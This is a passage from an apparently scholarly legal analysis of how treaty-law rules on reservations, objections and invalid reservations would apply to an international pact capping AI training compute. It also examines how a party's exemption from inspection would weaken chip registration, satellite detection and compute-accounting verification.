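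Fitzmaurice's idea survives in Article 60(2)(c), part of the rule on breach. Normally a party specially affected by another's serious violation may suspend the treaty only between itself and the violator. Article 60(2)(c) allows any innocent party to suspend its own performance towards all the others if the treaty is of such a character that one party's serious violation radically changes every party's position. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind. A state that could stop performing only towards the violator would still owe it to the other parties to stay disarmed.

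A reservation can put the other parties in the same position as a breach, except that they know about it in advance. A Japanese training run of 10^25 FLOP would alarm Japan's rivals whether Japan hid it or had exempted it when joining. But Article 60(2)(c), unlike Article 20(2), does not require a limited number of states. A worldwide cap could contain interdependent duties, and so allow every party to respond to a breach, but involve too many states for Article 20(2) to apply.

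The International Law Commission's case for tolerating reservations to large treaties does not apply to a cap on AI training. The Commission argues in the commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* that reservations would materially damage a treaty only if a number of states made fairly substantial ones. A single substantial reservation by the United States or China would be enough to materially damage a training cap.

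The commentary also addresses the complaint that a reserving state enjoys the other parties' restraint without matching it, since they must still keep the whole treaty because they owe it to one another. The Commission replied that the reserving state would enjoy the same restraint if it stayed outside the treaty completely, so its joining on limited terms makes nobody worse off. This is a good reply for most treaties, but the Commission accepted that the complaint might matter where the other state would never itself have consented. That would be the normal situation in a pact on AI training. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting a limit of 10^24 FLOP while China reserved a right to train at 10^26, or China accepting the reverse.

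Lawyers would look for proof of this in the text, starting with the title and preamble. The preamble of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* recognises that the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". This is useful but indirect evidence. A state that needs to check on every other party presumably cares whether they all perform, but a reserving state could answer that it will comply with every duty it has accepted and let inspectors confirm this. The Miotti draft's preamble is slightly better evidence because it expresses determination to end "race dynamics between countries", which would continue if one of the leading countries kept competing.

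The other side could also cite the book draft's preamble, which begins with alarm that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. A reserving state could argue that a government that believed this would refuse to build such a system even if its rivals went ahead, because its own citizens would die too. The duty would then be integral, like the duty not to commit genocide, and would not depend on what other states did.

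This argument has some force for the ban on superintelligence but much less for the cap on training. By 2025, developers had trained dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP without causing a catastrophe. A state that stays below that level gives up useful and profitable systems for a margin of safety, which is worth little if its rivals do not keep it too. So the ban may be partly integral, while the cap remains interdependent.

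### Later members, special roles and separable parts

All three drafts invite more states to join over time, but Article 20(2) counts only the states that negotiated. A reserving state could still argue that a treaty open to the world was never a bargain among a few, though openness is compatible with mutual reliance. The founders want newcomers because any outsider with enough chips could undo their work, and they want newcomers to accept the full cap for the same reason.

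The main difficulty would arise if the pact grew. With sixty members instead of ten, any one of them could keep out the next applicant by objecting to a minor reservation, perhaps because of a quarrel unrelated to AI. A tribunal might hesitate to conclude that the founders wanted this. The invitation to later members therefore weakens the case for applying the rule but does not defeat it.

The special position of the United States and China creates a different problem. Under the MIRI draft, for example, China would have powers over French training runs that France would not have over Chinese ones. This inequality does not by itself prevent the treaty from applying in its entirety. A treaty applies in full when every party has the rights and duties that the text gives it, even if the text gives some states different duties from others. This differs from a treaty that lets each member choose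 which provisions to accept.

The MIRI draft's amendment rule, which at first lets the United States and China change the text by agreement between themselves, is harder to reconcile with Article 20(2). France could block a Japanese reservation exempting a research laboratory, but could not stop the United States and China from adding the same exemption by amendment. It would be odd for France to have a veto over a small exemption but not over the size of the cap. A tribunal could reasonably infer that the members had left such decisions to the two leading powers, and that unanimity was not essential.

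The book draft is more consistent with the rule, since an amendment requires every party's acceptance. However, its Executive Council may authorise exceptions by a two-thirds vote for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including for runs above the cap of 10^24 FLOP. Members would therefore accept in advance that some exceptions could pass against their wishes. These exceptions can be defended as different from reservations, because the agency's Director-General must consider the activity safe and the agency must supervise any run above the cap, whereas a state that makes a reservation writes its own exception. This defence seems persuasive, but the exceptions still make "in its entirety" a less exact description of what the parties agreed.

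Finally, some provisions can work without the rest of the treaty. The Miotti draft requires a hotline between national leaders and protection for whistleblowers who report dangerous AI development. In Fitzmaurice's terms, the hotline is mostly reciprocal, since a line between Paris and Delhi works even if Tokyo has none. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents without agreeing to any cap. Whistleblower protection looks closer to an integral duty, although it also helps verification, because engineers are more likely to report a secret training run if they don't fear prison.

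A strict reading of Article 20(2) would leave the rule with almost nothing to govern, because almost every treaty contains something its members could do without. On that reading, these provisions would keep the rule from applying here, since applying the treaty "in its entirety" was not essential to the parties if they could have managed without the hotline.

Article 20(2) refers to the treaty as a whole, so a pact that is mainly about the cap would most likely fall under the rule in full, including its hotline. It would be more attractive to require every party's acceptance for a reservation to the cap and only one party's for a reservation to the hotline, but Article 20(2) has no provision for separating clauses in this way. The Convention does separate clauses in Article 44(3), which sometimes lets a state with a ground for ending or suspending a treaty apply it to particular clauses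 only. One condition is that those clauses were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent. Negotiators who wanted more freedom for reservations to the hotline could put the hotline in a separate agreement.

### If the pact also founds an agency

The book draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency, so under Article 20(3) a reservation would need acceptance by the agency's competent organ.

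Suppose twelve states negotiate a pact that includes the book draft's institutions, and thirty more have joined by the time Canada applies. Canada wants a reservation exempting medical models trained with up to 10^25 FLOP. Most members do not mind, but India objects. India's objection keeps Canada out if Article 20(2) applies, whereas Article 20(3) lets the agency accept the reservation without India. In that case, the 2011 guidelines do not require India's individual acceptance and treat its view as an opinion without legal effect.

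The outcome would also depend on which organ was competent to accept the reservation. Under the guidelines, and subject to the organisation's own rules, this is the organ that admits members, amends the founding treaty or interprets it. If the book draft's Executive Council had the power, a majority would be enough, since the Council decides by majority unless a special rule applies. That would be eight votes with all fifteen members present, and perhaps six with only the required ten. If the power instead belonged to those who can amend the treaty, every party would have to agree, and the conflict with Article 20(2) would disappear. In the MIRI draft, the amending body is an Executive Council of the United States and China. If that draft's institutions amount to an international organisation, those two states alone would decide on Canada's reservation.

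The conflict hardly affects the founding members. Under the guidelines, while a founding treaty is not yet in force, a reservation counts as accepted only if no signatory objects within twelve months of receiving notice of it. One objection therefore blocks it under either Article 20(2) or Article 20(3). Article 20(3) is even stricter during this period, because a state that has signed but not ratified can also object, whereas under Article 20(2) only states that have consented to be bound can block a reservation. Once the treaty is in force, the agency's silence is no longer enough, and it must accept the reservation either expressly or by admitting the state.

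For a state that joins later, the text is open to argument because nothing gives either Article 20(2) or Article 20(3) priority over the other. The best reading of the words is probably that Canada would need both the agency's approval and every party's acceptance, since each provision sets out what a reservation "requires" and Canada could satisfy both. Canada's lawyers would reply that the guidelines do not require individual acceptance when an organ decides, and that the agency would have no real decision to make if it had to wait for every member.

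Negotiators could avoid the problem by using two treaties. According to the notes to the book draft, different treaties would probably cover different parts of its scheme, as happened with nuclear weapons. One treaty created the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later limited the spread of weapons. The Miotti draft would also lead to two treaties, because its parties promise only to negotiate the creation of an agency. Article 20(3) would then govern reservations to the agency's founding treaty, while Article 20(2) or the general default rule would still govern reservations to the treaty that sets the cap.

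### How the cases compare

| Pact | Does every party have to accept a reservation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China only, closed to others | The rule does not apply | A request for a change reopens the negotiations |
| Three to about fifteen negotiating states, with a cap and inspections | Yes, as clearly as the test allows | Few negotiators and interdependent duties |
| The same group, with the pact open to later members | Probably | The rule counts negotiating states, but openness weakens the evidence of intention |
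| United States and China negotiate and keep the power to amend; others join later | Uncertain | Later members have no veto over amendments |
| A small group whose pact also founds an agency | Yes before entry into force; uncertain afterwards | Article 20(3) may give the decision to an organ of the agency |
| NATO members and China | Doubtful | 33 negotiating states |
| A text that most of the world's states negotiate | No | The number is not limited |
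| A small group that agrees only on a hotline | No | The duties work between pairs of states |

One sentence in the treaty could settle all the doubtful cases: "A reservation to this Agreement has no effect unless every State that has consented to be bound accepts it, whatever any organ of the Agency decides." Nobody would have to count the negotiating states or work out what each regarded as essential. The sentence would displace both Article 20(3) and the general default rule, since each applies only if the treaty does not provide otherwise. It would also bind the United States as a term of the pact, whether or not Article 20(2) is customary law. Under Article 24(4) of the Convention, provisions on reservations apply from the moment the states adopt the text, so the sentence would govern a reservation attached to the first ratification, even before the pact enters into force.

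## What happens when a state attaches a reservation

Four states, A, B, C and D, negotiate and sign a pact that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and opens every large data centre to inspectors. The pact has no article on reservations, creates no agency and enters into force on the third ratification. A, B and C ratify. D ratifies on 1 March and attaches a statement: "D does not accept inspection of data centres operated by its armed forces."

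The cap of 10^24 FLOP still applies to all of D's data centres, including the military ones, but the other states would have to trust D to comply at those sites.

### Filing and notification

Under Article 23 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, D must make its reservation in writing. If D had made the reservation when signing, it would have had to confirm it when ratifying, and the reservation would date from the confirmation. Under the 2011 guidelines (Centre for International Law text), D should also give its reasons if possible, and must word the reservation clearly enough for others to judge whether it fits the treaty's purpose. "D will admit inspectors subject to its national security laws" would be too vague, because no other government could tell which buildings it covered.

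D's wording is clearer than that, but it doesn't name the data centres. In two years D could transfer a commercial data centre to its army and claim that the reservation covered it. A would reply that D was widening its reservation, which the guidelines allow only if no contracting state opposes it. D would answer that the words had always covered whatever its armed forces operate. A list of named sites would prevent this dispute, so A would be wise to ask for one before accepting the reservation.

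The rule on widening also applies to a state that files its first reservation after joining. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, the late reservation is allowed only if no contracting state opposes it within twelve months. Armenia made a late reservation to the Vienna Convention itself, rejecting Article 66, which sends certain disputes to a court or to conciliation. The United Nations circulated the reservation, no party objected, and the UN list of reservations dates it 13 July 2006, a year after circulation. In a pact among rivals, at least one state would probably object to a late reservation.

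D sends its reservation to the depositary, which passes it on to the contracting states and to any other state entitled to join. Each state's time to reply starts on the day it receives the notice. The depositary checks that the reservation is in proper form but does not decide whether it is valid.

D may therefore look like a party before the other states have responded to its reservation. In *An Objection to a Reservation is Definitely not an Acceptance*, Pellet and Müller (2011) describe how Pakistan joined the UN convention against terrorist financing on 17 June 2009 with reservations to three articles. Two days later, the UN announced that the convention would enter into force for Pakistan on 17 July, although the other parties normally have twelve months to respond. If the UN were the depositary of the training pact, D could appear on the list of parties within weeks, while A, B and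 C were still deciding whether to accept it as a party.

### Can a state reserve against inspection?

Because the pact has no provision on reservations, D's reservation only has to be compatible with the pact's object and purpose. Under guideline 3.1.5, a reservation is incompatible if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing.

The starting point of Guideline 3.1.5.7 favours D, because it says that a reservation excluding monitoring is not in itself incompatible with a treaty's purpose. This rule makes sense for many treaties. For example, a state that rejects reports by a human rights committee still owes its citizens the rights in the treaty, and journalists, lawyers and the citizens themselves can often see whether it respects them. But outsiders can see far less of a training run inside a closed military building.

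The guideline has two exceptions. Under the first, a reservation is incompatible if it purports to exclude or modify a provision essential to the treaty's reason for existing. D's best argument is that the pact exists to limit training, and inspection is only a means to that end. A would reply that no party would have accepted the limit without a way to check it. The preamble of the book draft supports A, because it bases the treaty's stability on the ability to verify compliance. A seems to have the better case, since a cap that rivals cannot check gives each a reason to cheat before the others do.

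The second exception applies when the purpose of a treaty is to set up monitoring, and a state uses a reservation to escape monitoring of a duty it has previously accepted. If the four states had agreed on the cap in one treaty and on inspections in a later one, D could not join the second while excluding its military sites from checks on the cap. In a single pact, D accepts the cap and rejects the inspections at the same time, so it has not "previously" accepted the cap, and A would do better to rely on the first exception.

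The size of the exemption also matters. For treaties with many interdependent duties, guideline 3.1.5.6 requires lawyers to consider that interdependence, the importance of the provision and how much the reservation affects the treaty. D's reservation probably fails this test, because it covers any number of military data centres of any size. A reservation for one named site with too few chips for a prohibited run would probably pass.

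The guidelines allow contracting states, monitoring bodies and courts to assess a reservation, but the pact has no court whose decision would bind the parties. State A may therefore regard the reservation as void while State B regards it as open to acceptance. The rules on replies apply only to permissible reservations, so we assume for now that State D's reservation is permissible.

### Replies and the twelve-month rule

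A accepts the reservation in writing in April, C objects in June, and B never answers.

Under Article 20(5), B's silence becomes acceptance twelve months after B received notice of the reservation. A state that joins the pact after those twelve months has only until the day it joins to object. The paragraph applies "for the purposes of paragraphs 2 and 4", and paragraph 2 requires every party's consent. So if C had also stayed silent, D would have entered with its exemption although two of the three parties had never expressed a view. This is odd for a rule about consent, but if every government had to answer in writing, one slow foreign ministry could keep a state out by accident.

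C's objection must be in writing and should give reasons if possible. C may object even if the reservation is permissible. It would be unsafe for C to object before D has filed a reservation. Under draft guidelines that the International Law Commission published in 2009, an objection to a future reservation had no legal effect. The final text omits that guideline, so the question is open.

A cannot withdraw its acceptance, even if it learns in May that D has moved its largest cluster under military command. It can still dispute what the reservation covers. But C may withdraw its objection at any time under Article 22, and the guidelines then presume that it has accepted the reservation. Once every state whose consent is necessary has accepted, the result is final, and a state that joins later cannot reopen it. A cautious government therefore has good reason to wait until the last weeks of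 the time allowed for a reply.

#### D's position while it waits

Under the every-party consent rule, D is not a contracting state until all three have accepted. Until then, D is not bound by the cap and need not admit inspectors anywhere, including its civilian data centres. A, B and C are already bound to one another, so for up to a year they would have to limit their training while D would not.

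D does have one weaker duty, under Article 18. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A training run of 10^26 FLOP during the waiting period would arguably break that duty, while one of 2 × 10^24 FLOP might not. The other three states would have no inspectors in D to report either run.

If the pact instead needed all four ratifications to enter into force, the wait for acceptance of the reservation would hold up every state. Guideline 4.2.2 allows a reserving state to count towards the required number before the others have accepted its reservation, but only if no contracting state opposes this. C could therefore delay the whole pact by opposing it.

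#### D's position after one refusal

C's objection keeps D out of the pact entirely, even though A has accepted D's reservation. This follows from Guideline 4.3.4, which covers treaties that require unanimous acceptance of reservations. Under the general default rule, C would also have to state that it rejects treaty relations with D, but here its objection is enough.

D can then become a full party by withdrawing its reservation, which needs nobody's consent under Article 22. It can also narrow the reservation, for example by admitting inspectors to all but one small site, and ask C to drop its objection. The others may not make new objections to a narrower reservation unless it discriminates between them, but C's existing objection stands until C withdraws it. If D keeps its reservation and C keeps its objection, D stays outside the treaty. Under guideline 4.3.8, if the reservation is valid,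 nobody can hold D to the treaty without it.

### The same reservation under three rules

| | Every-party consent rule | General default rule | Clause banning reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts, B is silent, C objects | D stays out | D joins with its exemption in April, when A accepts | The reservation is void, whatever the others reply |
| All three stay silent | D joins with its exemption after twelve months | D joins with its exemption after twelve months | The reservation is void |
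| Can the others inspect D's military data centres? | No: D is either outside or exempt | No | Yes, if D is a party |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the rule applies to the pact | What C gains by objecting | Whether D is a party |

Under the general default rule, A's acceptance of the reservation is enough to make D a party to the pact, and an ordinary objection from C does not stop the pact from applying between C and D. Under Article 21(3), the provisions to which the reservation relates do not apply between those two states, to the extent of the reservation, so neither may inspect the other's military data centres. The result would have been the same under Article 21(1) if C had accepted the reservation.

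Pellet and Müller argue that acceptance and objection nevertheless have different effects, and they are right about entry into the treaty. If A, B and C had all objected, D could not have joined, because no state would have accepted its reservation. But once A has accepted it and D has joined, an ordinary objection does not get C any inspections.

C has two stronger responses, and Britain has used both against reservations to Article 66 of the Vienna Convention. That article provides for settling disputes about Part V, which deals with invalid and terminated treaties. In 2002, Britain responded to Vietnam's reservation by refusing to accept the Convention's entry into force between the two countries. Its 1987 response to the Soviet Union was more limited. Britain said that Article 66 and Part V were inseparable, and declared that its treaty relations with the Soviet Union did not include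 Part V.

If D's reservation excludes inspections, C could object and declare that the cap does not apply between C and D either. The guidelines allow an objecting state to exclude provisions that are sufficiently linked to the reserved ones, but only if the treaty's purpose survives between the two states. A training pact without its cap would probably fail that condition. Even if C could exclude the cap, it would gain nothing, because the cap would still bind it toward A and B.

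### Why the cap cannot work in pairs

Under the default rule, a treaty with reservations becomes a set of relations between pairs of states, and four parties form six pairs. Article 21(2) leaves the pact unchanged among A, B and C, so those three pairs have full inspection. In the three pairs that include D, neither state can inspect the other's military data centres. If C rejects treaty relations with D, the pact does not apply between them.

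In many treaties, a state's reservation can also limit what other parties owe it. If state D joins an extradition treaty but reserves the right not to hand over its own nationals, state A can refuse to hand over its nationals to D while still sending them to state B. The prospect of this loss discourages states from making reservations casually.

Inspection duties can be divided between pairs of states in theory but not in practice. A could bar D's inspectors from A's military data centres and admit those from B and C. But if the inspectors worked as a joint team, or reported to all the parties, D would receive the findings anyway. A would also gain little by closing its own sites to D, since it wants to inspect D's.

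The cap is an interdependent duty, so it cannot be divided into separate duties between pairs of states. Even if C has rejected treaty relations with D, C cannot train a model at 10^26 FLOP without breaking its promise to A and B. D therefore benefits from C's restraint without giving C any right in return.

Guideline 4.2.5 covers this kind of duty. When the nature of an obligation prevents reciprocal application, the other parties' obligations stay as they were. If D had exempted its military laboratories from the cap itself, A, B and C would have remained capped in full, and D would have lost nothing by its exemption. The default rule therefore removes the usual disadvantage of making a reservation to a training pact, which is a strong practical reason to prefer requiring every party's consent.

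### Reservations under another name

D may try to avoid filing a reservation if it expects C to object. It could instead declare that it understands the term "data centre" to mean one under civilian administration. Under guideline 1.3.1, lawyers look for D's intention by reading its words in good faith and in light of the treaty. If the treaty plainly covers military data centres, D's declaration removes part of its duty and is therefore a reservation.

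A more tempting approach is to promise the same result by other means. D could state that its own military inspectorate will examine the sites and send the other parties signed certificates, which D considers equivalent to foreign inspection. Under Guideline 1.1.2, this is a reservation. Even if D sincerely believes its certificates are as good, the other parties agreed to inspect the sites themselves, and D is replacing its duty to admit their inspectors with a duty of its own design.

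Not every statement about methods is a reservation. If D announces that its defence ministry will escort the inspectors, it is describing how it will organise its duty at home, and guideline 1.5.2 excludes such statements from the rules on reservations. An offer by D to use sealed cameras instead of visits would be harder to classify, because the answer would depend on how precisely the pact describes an inspection. Negotiators who want to allow equivalent methods should specify in the text who decides whether a method is equivalent.

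The other parties are the first to decide whether D's statement is a reservation or an interpretation. Any of them may declare that it treats the statement as a reservation, which the guidelines call recharacterisation. The declaration does not bind the others, so A could treat the statement as a reservation while B treats it as an interpretation.

Ignoring a statement that might be a reservation is risky, because silence counts as acceptance of a reservation after twelve months, although it does not count as approval of an interpretative declaration. Suppose A, B and C regard D's statement on certificates as a harmless declaration and ignore it. In the thirteenth month, D could concede that the statement was a reservation and argue that nobody objected in time. D would look dishonest, and a tribunal might not let it benefit from having called the statement a declaration, but the guidelines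 do not clearly prevent the argument. A careful government would object to any doubtful statement "in so far as it is a reservation".

If the pact provides for a court, the court can decide whether a reservation is valid. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that what Switzerland had called an interpretative declaration on the right to a fair hearing was a reservation, that the reservation was invalid, and that Switzerland was bound by the treaty without it.

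### When the reservation is invalid

The last part of that judgment is the most disputed. Guideline 4.5.1 makes a reservation void if it is impermissible or fails the formal requirements, but it does not settle what happens to the ratification to which the state attached it.

The Vienna Convention contains no rule on the effect of a prohibited reservation. In a draft commentary, the International Law Commission (2010) called this omission one of the most serious gaps in the Convention's treatment of reservations. At the 1968 session of the conference that drafted the Convention, the United States proposed wording that would have kept states from accepting a prohibited reservation. Humphrey Waldock, the conference's expert consultant, thought the wording only restated the existing rule. The proposal went to the drafting committee and never reappeared, and the conference records do not explain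 why.

Lawyers have defended three views of what happens if D's reservation is invalid. The oldest is that D's ratification is void too, because D consented only to a treaty with the exemption. The second is that D is a party but the inspection provisions do not apply to its military sites, which gives D what it wanted despite the invalid reservation. Britain's comments in the 1990s on invalid reservations to human rights treaties implied roughly this result. The third is severance, which removes the reservation and leaves D bound by the whole treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee took this view in 1994, as have some governments. When Guatemala ratified the Vienna Convention with several reservations, Finland and Denmark objected and declared the Convention in force between themselves and Guatemala "without Guatemala benefitting from these reservations".

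*Reservations as Unilateral Acts* traces the uncertainty about invalid reservations to the decline of the contractual view of treaties. Under that view, a reservation's effect depended entirely on the other states' replies, so lawyers needed no theory of invalidity. Once some reservations are void regardless of those replies, lawyers have to decide what the reserving state consented to.

Under the Commission's compromise in guideline 4.5.3, whether D is bound depends on its intention. D is presumed to be bound by the agreement without the benefit of its reservation, unless it has expressed a contrary intention or such an intention is otherwise clear. But D may announce "at any time" that it does not intend to be bound without the reservation.

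This is a sensible compromise for a human rights treaty, because it keeps most states in and binds none against its will. In a training pact, it would make it easy for D to escape its obligations. D could ratify with an invalid reservation, attend meetings and inspect its rivals for five years. Then, when inspectors demanded to enter a military site, it could announce that it had never agreed to be bound without the exemption. D would argue that the strict withdrawal conditions in the 2025 drafts did not apply, because it had never been bound.

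Several arms control treaties ban reservations. Such a clause would remove any doubt that D's reservation is invalid, but it would not by itself settle whether D is a party. The parties might also set the ban aside under pressure from an important state. Switzerland joined the League of Nations with a reservation protecting its neutrality, although the League's Covenant prohibited reservations.

Negotiators can specify in the treaty what happens when a state attaches a reservation. European governments did this in a 1970 agreement on the crews of international road vehicles, which the International Law Commission quotes. The agreement allows one specified reservation. Any other goes to all the states that have already joined, and is accepted if none of them objects within six months. If one objects, the reserving state's ratification has no effect unless it withdraws the reservation. A training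 pact could copy this rule on objections, which would make it clear to every state whether a state whose reservation drew an objection was a full party or not a party at all.

### A veto that states can trade

The rule that every party must consent to a reservation lets C block an exemption it considers dangerous, but C can also use this veto to bargain when it has no such concern. It might object to D's reservation and offer to withdraw the objection if D relaxes its export controls on chips. Article 22 makes this easy because it lets C withdraw an objection at any time.

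C's bargaining power depends on whether its threat to keep D out is credible. If D has little computing capacity, C loses little by excluding it. If D is the United States or China, the cap is nearly useless without it, so A and B will press C to accept the exemption. The veto is therefore weakest against the states whose exemptions would do the most damage, and a unanimity rule alone will not stop a leading power from getting an exemption if it is prepared to stay outside.

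The pact could make it harder for a state to trade its veto for concessions by giving an objection effect only if the objecting state explains how the reservation would hinder verification of the cap. It could also require the parties to publish any promise made in return for withdrawing an objection. C could usually find some technical reason to object, so these rules would limit the abuse but not end it.

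Requiring two objections instead of one would do more to stop a single state from holding out for concessions. But if A, B and D were allies, C could no longer protect itself against an exemption for D and would probably refuse to join. Among a few rivals, the single veto is worth the risk of a holdout. A higher threshold makes more sense after the pact has grown, provided the founders write the change into the original text.

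### Twelve months is too long

A government may need a year to consider a reservation, but in a training pact the reserving state could use that year to train. At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^19 operations per second. They would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in roughly 28 hours, and in twelve months they could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 300 times the cap. The state would be free to do this while its reservation was pending, subject only to the vague duty in Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

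Article 20(5) applies unless the treaty provides otherwise, so the parties can choose a shorter period. The road transport agreement uses six months, which would halve the wait. Sixty days seems more suitable for a small group whose experts already know one another's data centres from the negotiations.

A shorter objection period makes accidental acceptance more likely if silence still counts as consent. A government in the middle of an election could miss the deadline and permanently lose its right to object. The pact should therefore treat silence as refusal. A slow or obstructive government could then block a reservation by doing nothing, but the reserving state could always join at once by withdrawing it. The pact should require every party to accept a reservation in writing, because a clause that only requires them to "accept" it would leave room for argument about whether silence counts.

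Even a sixty-day deadline would leave D free to train above the cap in the meantime. The agreement could prevent this by applying provisionally before it enters into force, which Article 25 of the Convention allows. The clause could read: "A State that ratifies with a reservation shall apply this Agreement provisionally from the date of deposit, except for the provisions it has reserved. The reservation fails unless every Party accepts it in writing within sixty days." D would then have to observe the cap from 1 March and admit inspectors to its civilian data centres while the others decided whether to accept its reservation on the military ones. D could end provisional application under Article 25(2) by notifying the others that it did not intend to join, but they would then at least know that it was no longer observing the cap.

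## What an exemption does to verification

The reservation in the four-state example kept inspectors out of one party's military data centres but left the cap in force there. Whether the other parties could still detect a breach depends largely on how many chips the exemption covers. It also depends on the type of check, because some checks, though not all, work only if every party submits to them.

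### How many chips reach the cap

The size of a training run is the product of four quantities:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

The peak speed of an H100 is 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and the share of peak speed they achieve in practice is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so about 325 H100s would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost roughly $10 million, a small sum for a defence ministry.

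A site of that size is hard to see from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Would satellite images reveal the site? |
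|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.9 × 10^22 | 5 years | No |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 292 days | No |
| 325 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 90 days | Probably not |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 29 days | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 70 hours | Usually, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 7 hours | Yes, and the owner would struggle to hide it |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt line is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but satellites might well miss sites with about 325 to 10,000 chips, which could break the cap within three months.

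The table assumes that all the chips work on a single run in 16-bit arithmetic and never break down. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and the 2025 drafts count 8-bit operations in full, so about 160 chips would be enough for a run in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues also assume 50% utilisation, which is why they expect 16 chips to reach the cap in two years rather than five.

Clusters of 16 chips are excused from monitoring because they are slow. The same reasoning would excuse an exempt site with 50 chips, provided that somebody had counted the chips and the owner did not link them to others, a condition the MIRI draft sets for small clusters. The reasoning works less well for the draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models, which 33 chips could reach in 90 days.

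Outside observation protects the parties better against a large breach of the cap than a small one. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about 32,500 chips, and satellites would probably reveal a site that large. A run slightly above the cap would be easier to hide, but it would not necessarily produce anything dangerous. Undetected runs of that size would still use up the cap's margin of safety.

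### Counting and registering chips

MIRI explains that to verify limits on AI, governments need to know where the chips are, how people use them and what the resulting systems can do. The easiest place to start counting chips is the factory, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Under the MIRI draft, monitors would follow each new chip from fabrication to a declared facility, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

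If a party exempts some of its data centres, this count still covers the chips going into them. Monitors would know that 2,000 chips had gone in, but not whether they were still there a year later.

If a party exempts itself entirely, the damage to verification depends on its role in making chips. If South Korea, home of two of the three memory makers, were exempt, monitors would lose a place to count chips bound for every other country. China has a growing chip industry, so if it were exempt, foreign sales records would not show how many chips it had. Exempting a country that makes no chips would do less harm, because exporters' records would still show roughly how many it had bought.

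Any fully exempt party would also make the search for hidden chips permanent. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the pact begins. But new chips could keep reaching an exempt party and disappear from the records.

The MIRI draft would unintentionally make a reservation against monitoring more harmful. It presumes approval for chip sales between parties and refusal for sales to outsiders, because only parties accept monitoring. A party with such a reservation could buy chips as easily as any other party but use them without being monitored. In this respect, keeping the state out of the agreement would be safer than admitting it with its reservation.

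Within 120 days, each party to the MIRI draft must register the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where they exist. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

The parties would start with poor records of who owns AI chips and where they are. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

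An exemption for some sites leaves a gap in the register, but the party can limit it by declaring how many chips the sites hold, even if it keeps their addresses secret. A full exemption does more damage than one covering only a government's own data centres. Scher and colleagues propose that domestic authorities find smaller clusters through compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with technicians. A fully exempt party would have no duty to search, so its private companies' clusters would also stay off the register.

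### Checking what the chips run

A register shows only what a party could train. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check what it does train, which resembles a financial audit. A data centre records what its chips have done, and inspectors confirm the record, for instance by rerunning some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

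At 40% utilisation, reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for almost 97% of them to rule out a breach. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.7%.

Inspectors could make up for imperfect records by limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. This would hinder training more than answering users' questions, which needs much less communication between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. On the assumptions used here, such a group would need about 228 days to reach the cap alone, and it could not efficiently join other groups to reach it sooner.

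An exempt site can make verification inconclusive. If 325 chips are exempt from inspection, they can supply 700,000 unexplained chip-hours in 90 days. Inspectors could account for every other chip in the country and still be unable to show that the party had kept to the cap. If the party exempts itself entirely, inspectors have no records to check and can only estimate its capacity.

### Why one exempt site casts doubt on the others

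Suppose production and import records show that a party has 50,000 chips, but inspectors find only 49,000 in its declared facilities. The missing 1,000 could reach the training cap in about a month. The party cannot just say that they broke, because the MIRI draft counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. If every site is open to inspection and the party cannot produce the chips, the other parties have good reason to suspect a breach.

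A party with an exempt military site can say that chips missing from its declared facilities are at that site. An honest government and a dishonest one would give the same answer, so inspectors could not tell them apart. The discrepancy, which would otherwise be useful evidence, would then prove very little. The party could explain unusual purchases of electricity or networking equipment the same way.

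An exemption also harms an honest party, which cannot prove that it isn't cheating at the exempt site. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that such suspicion could undermine the whole agreement. A single closed site would give each government's sceptics something to cite.

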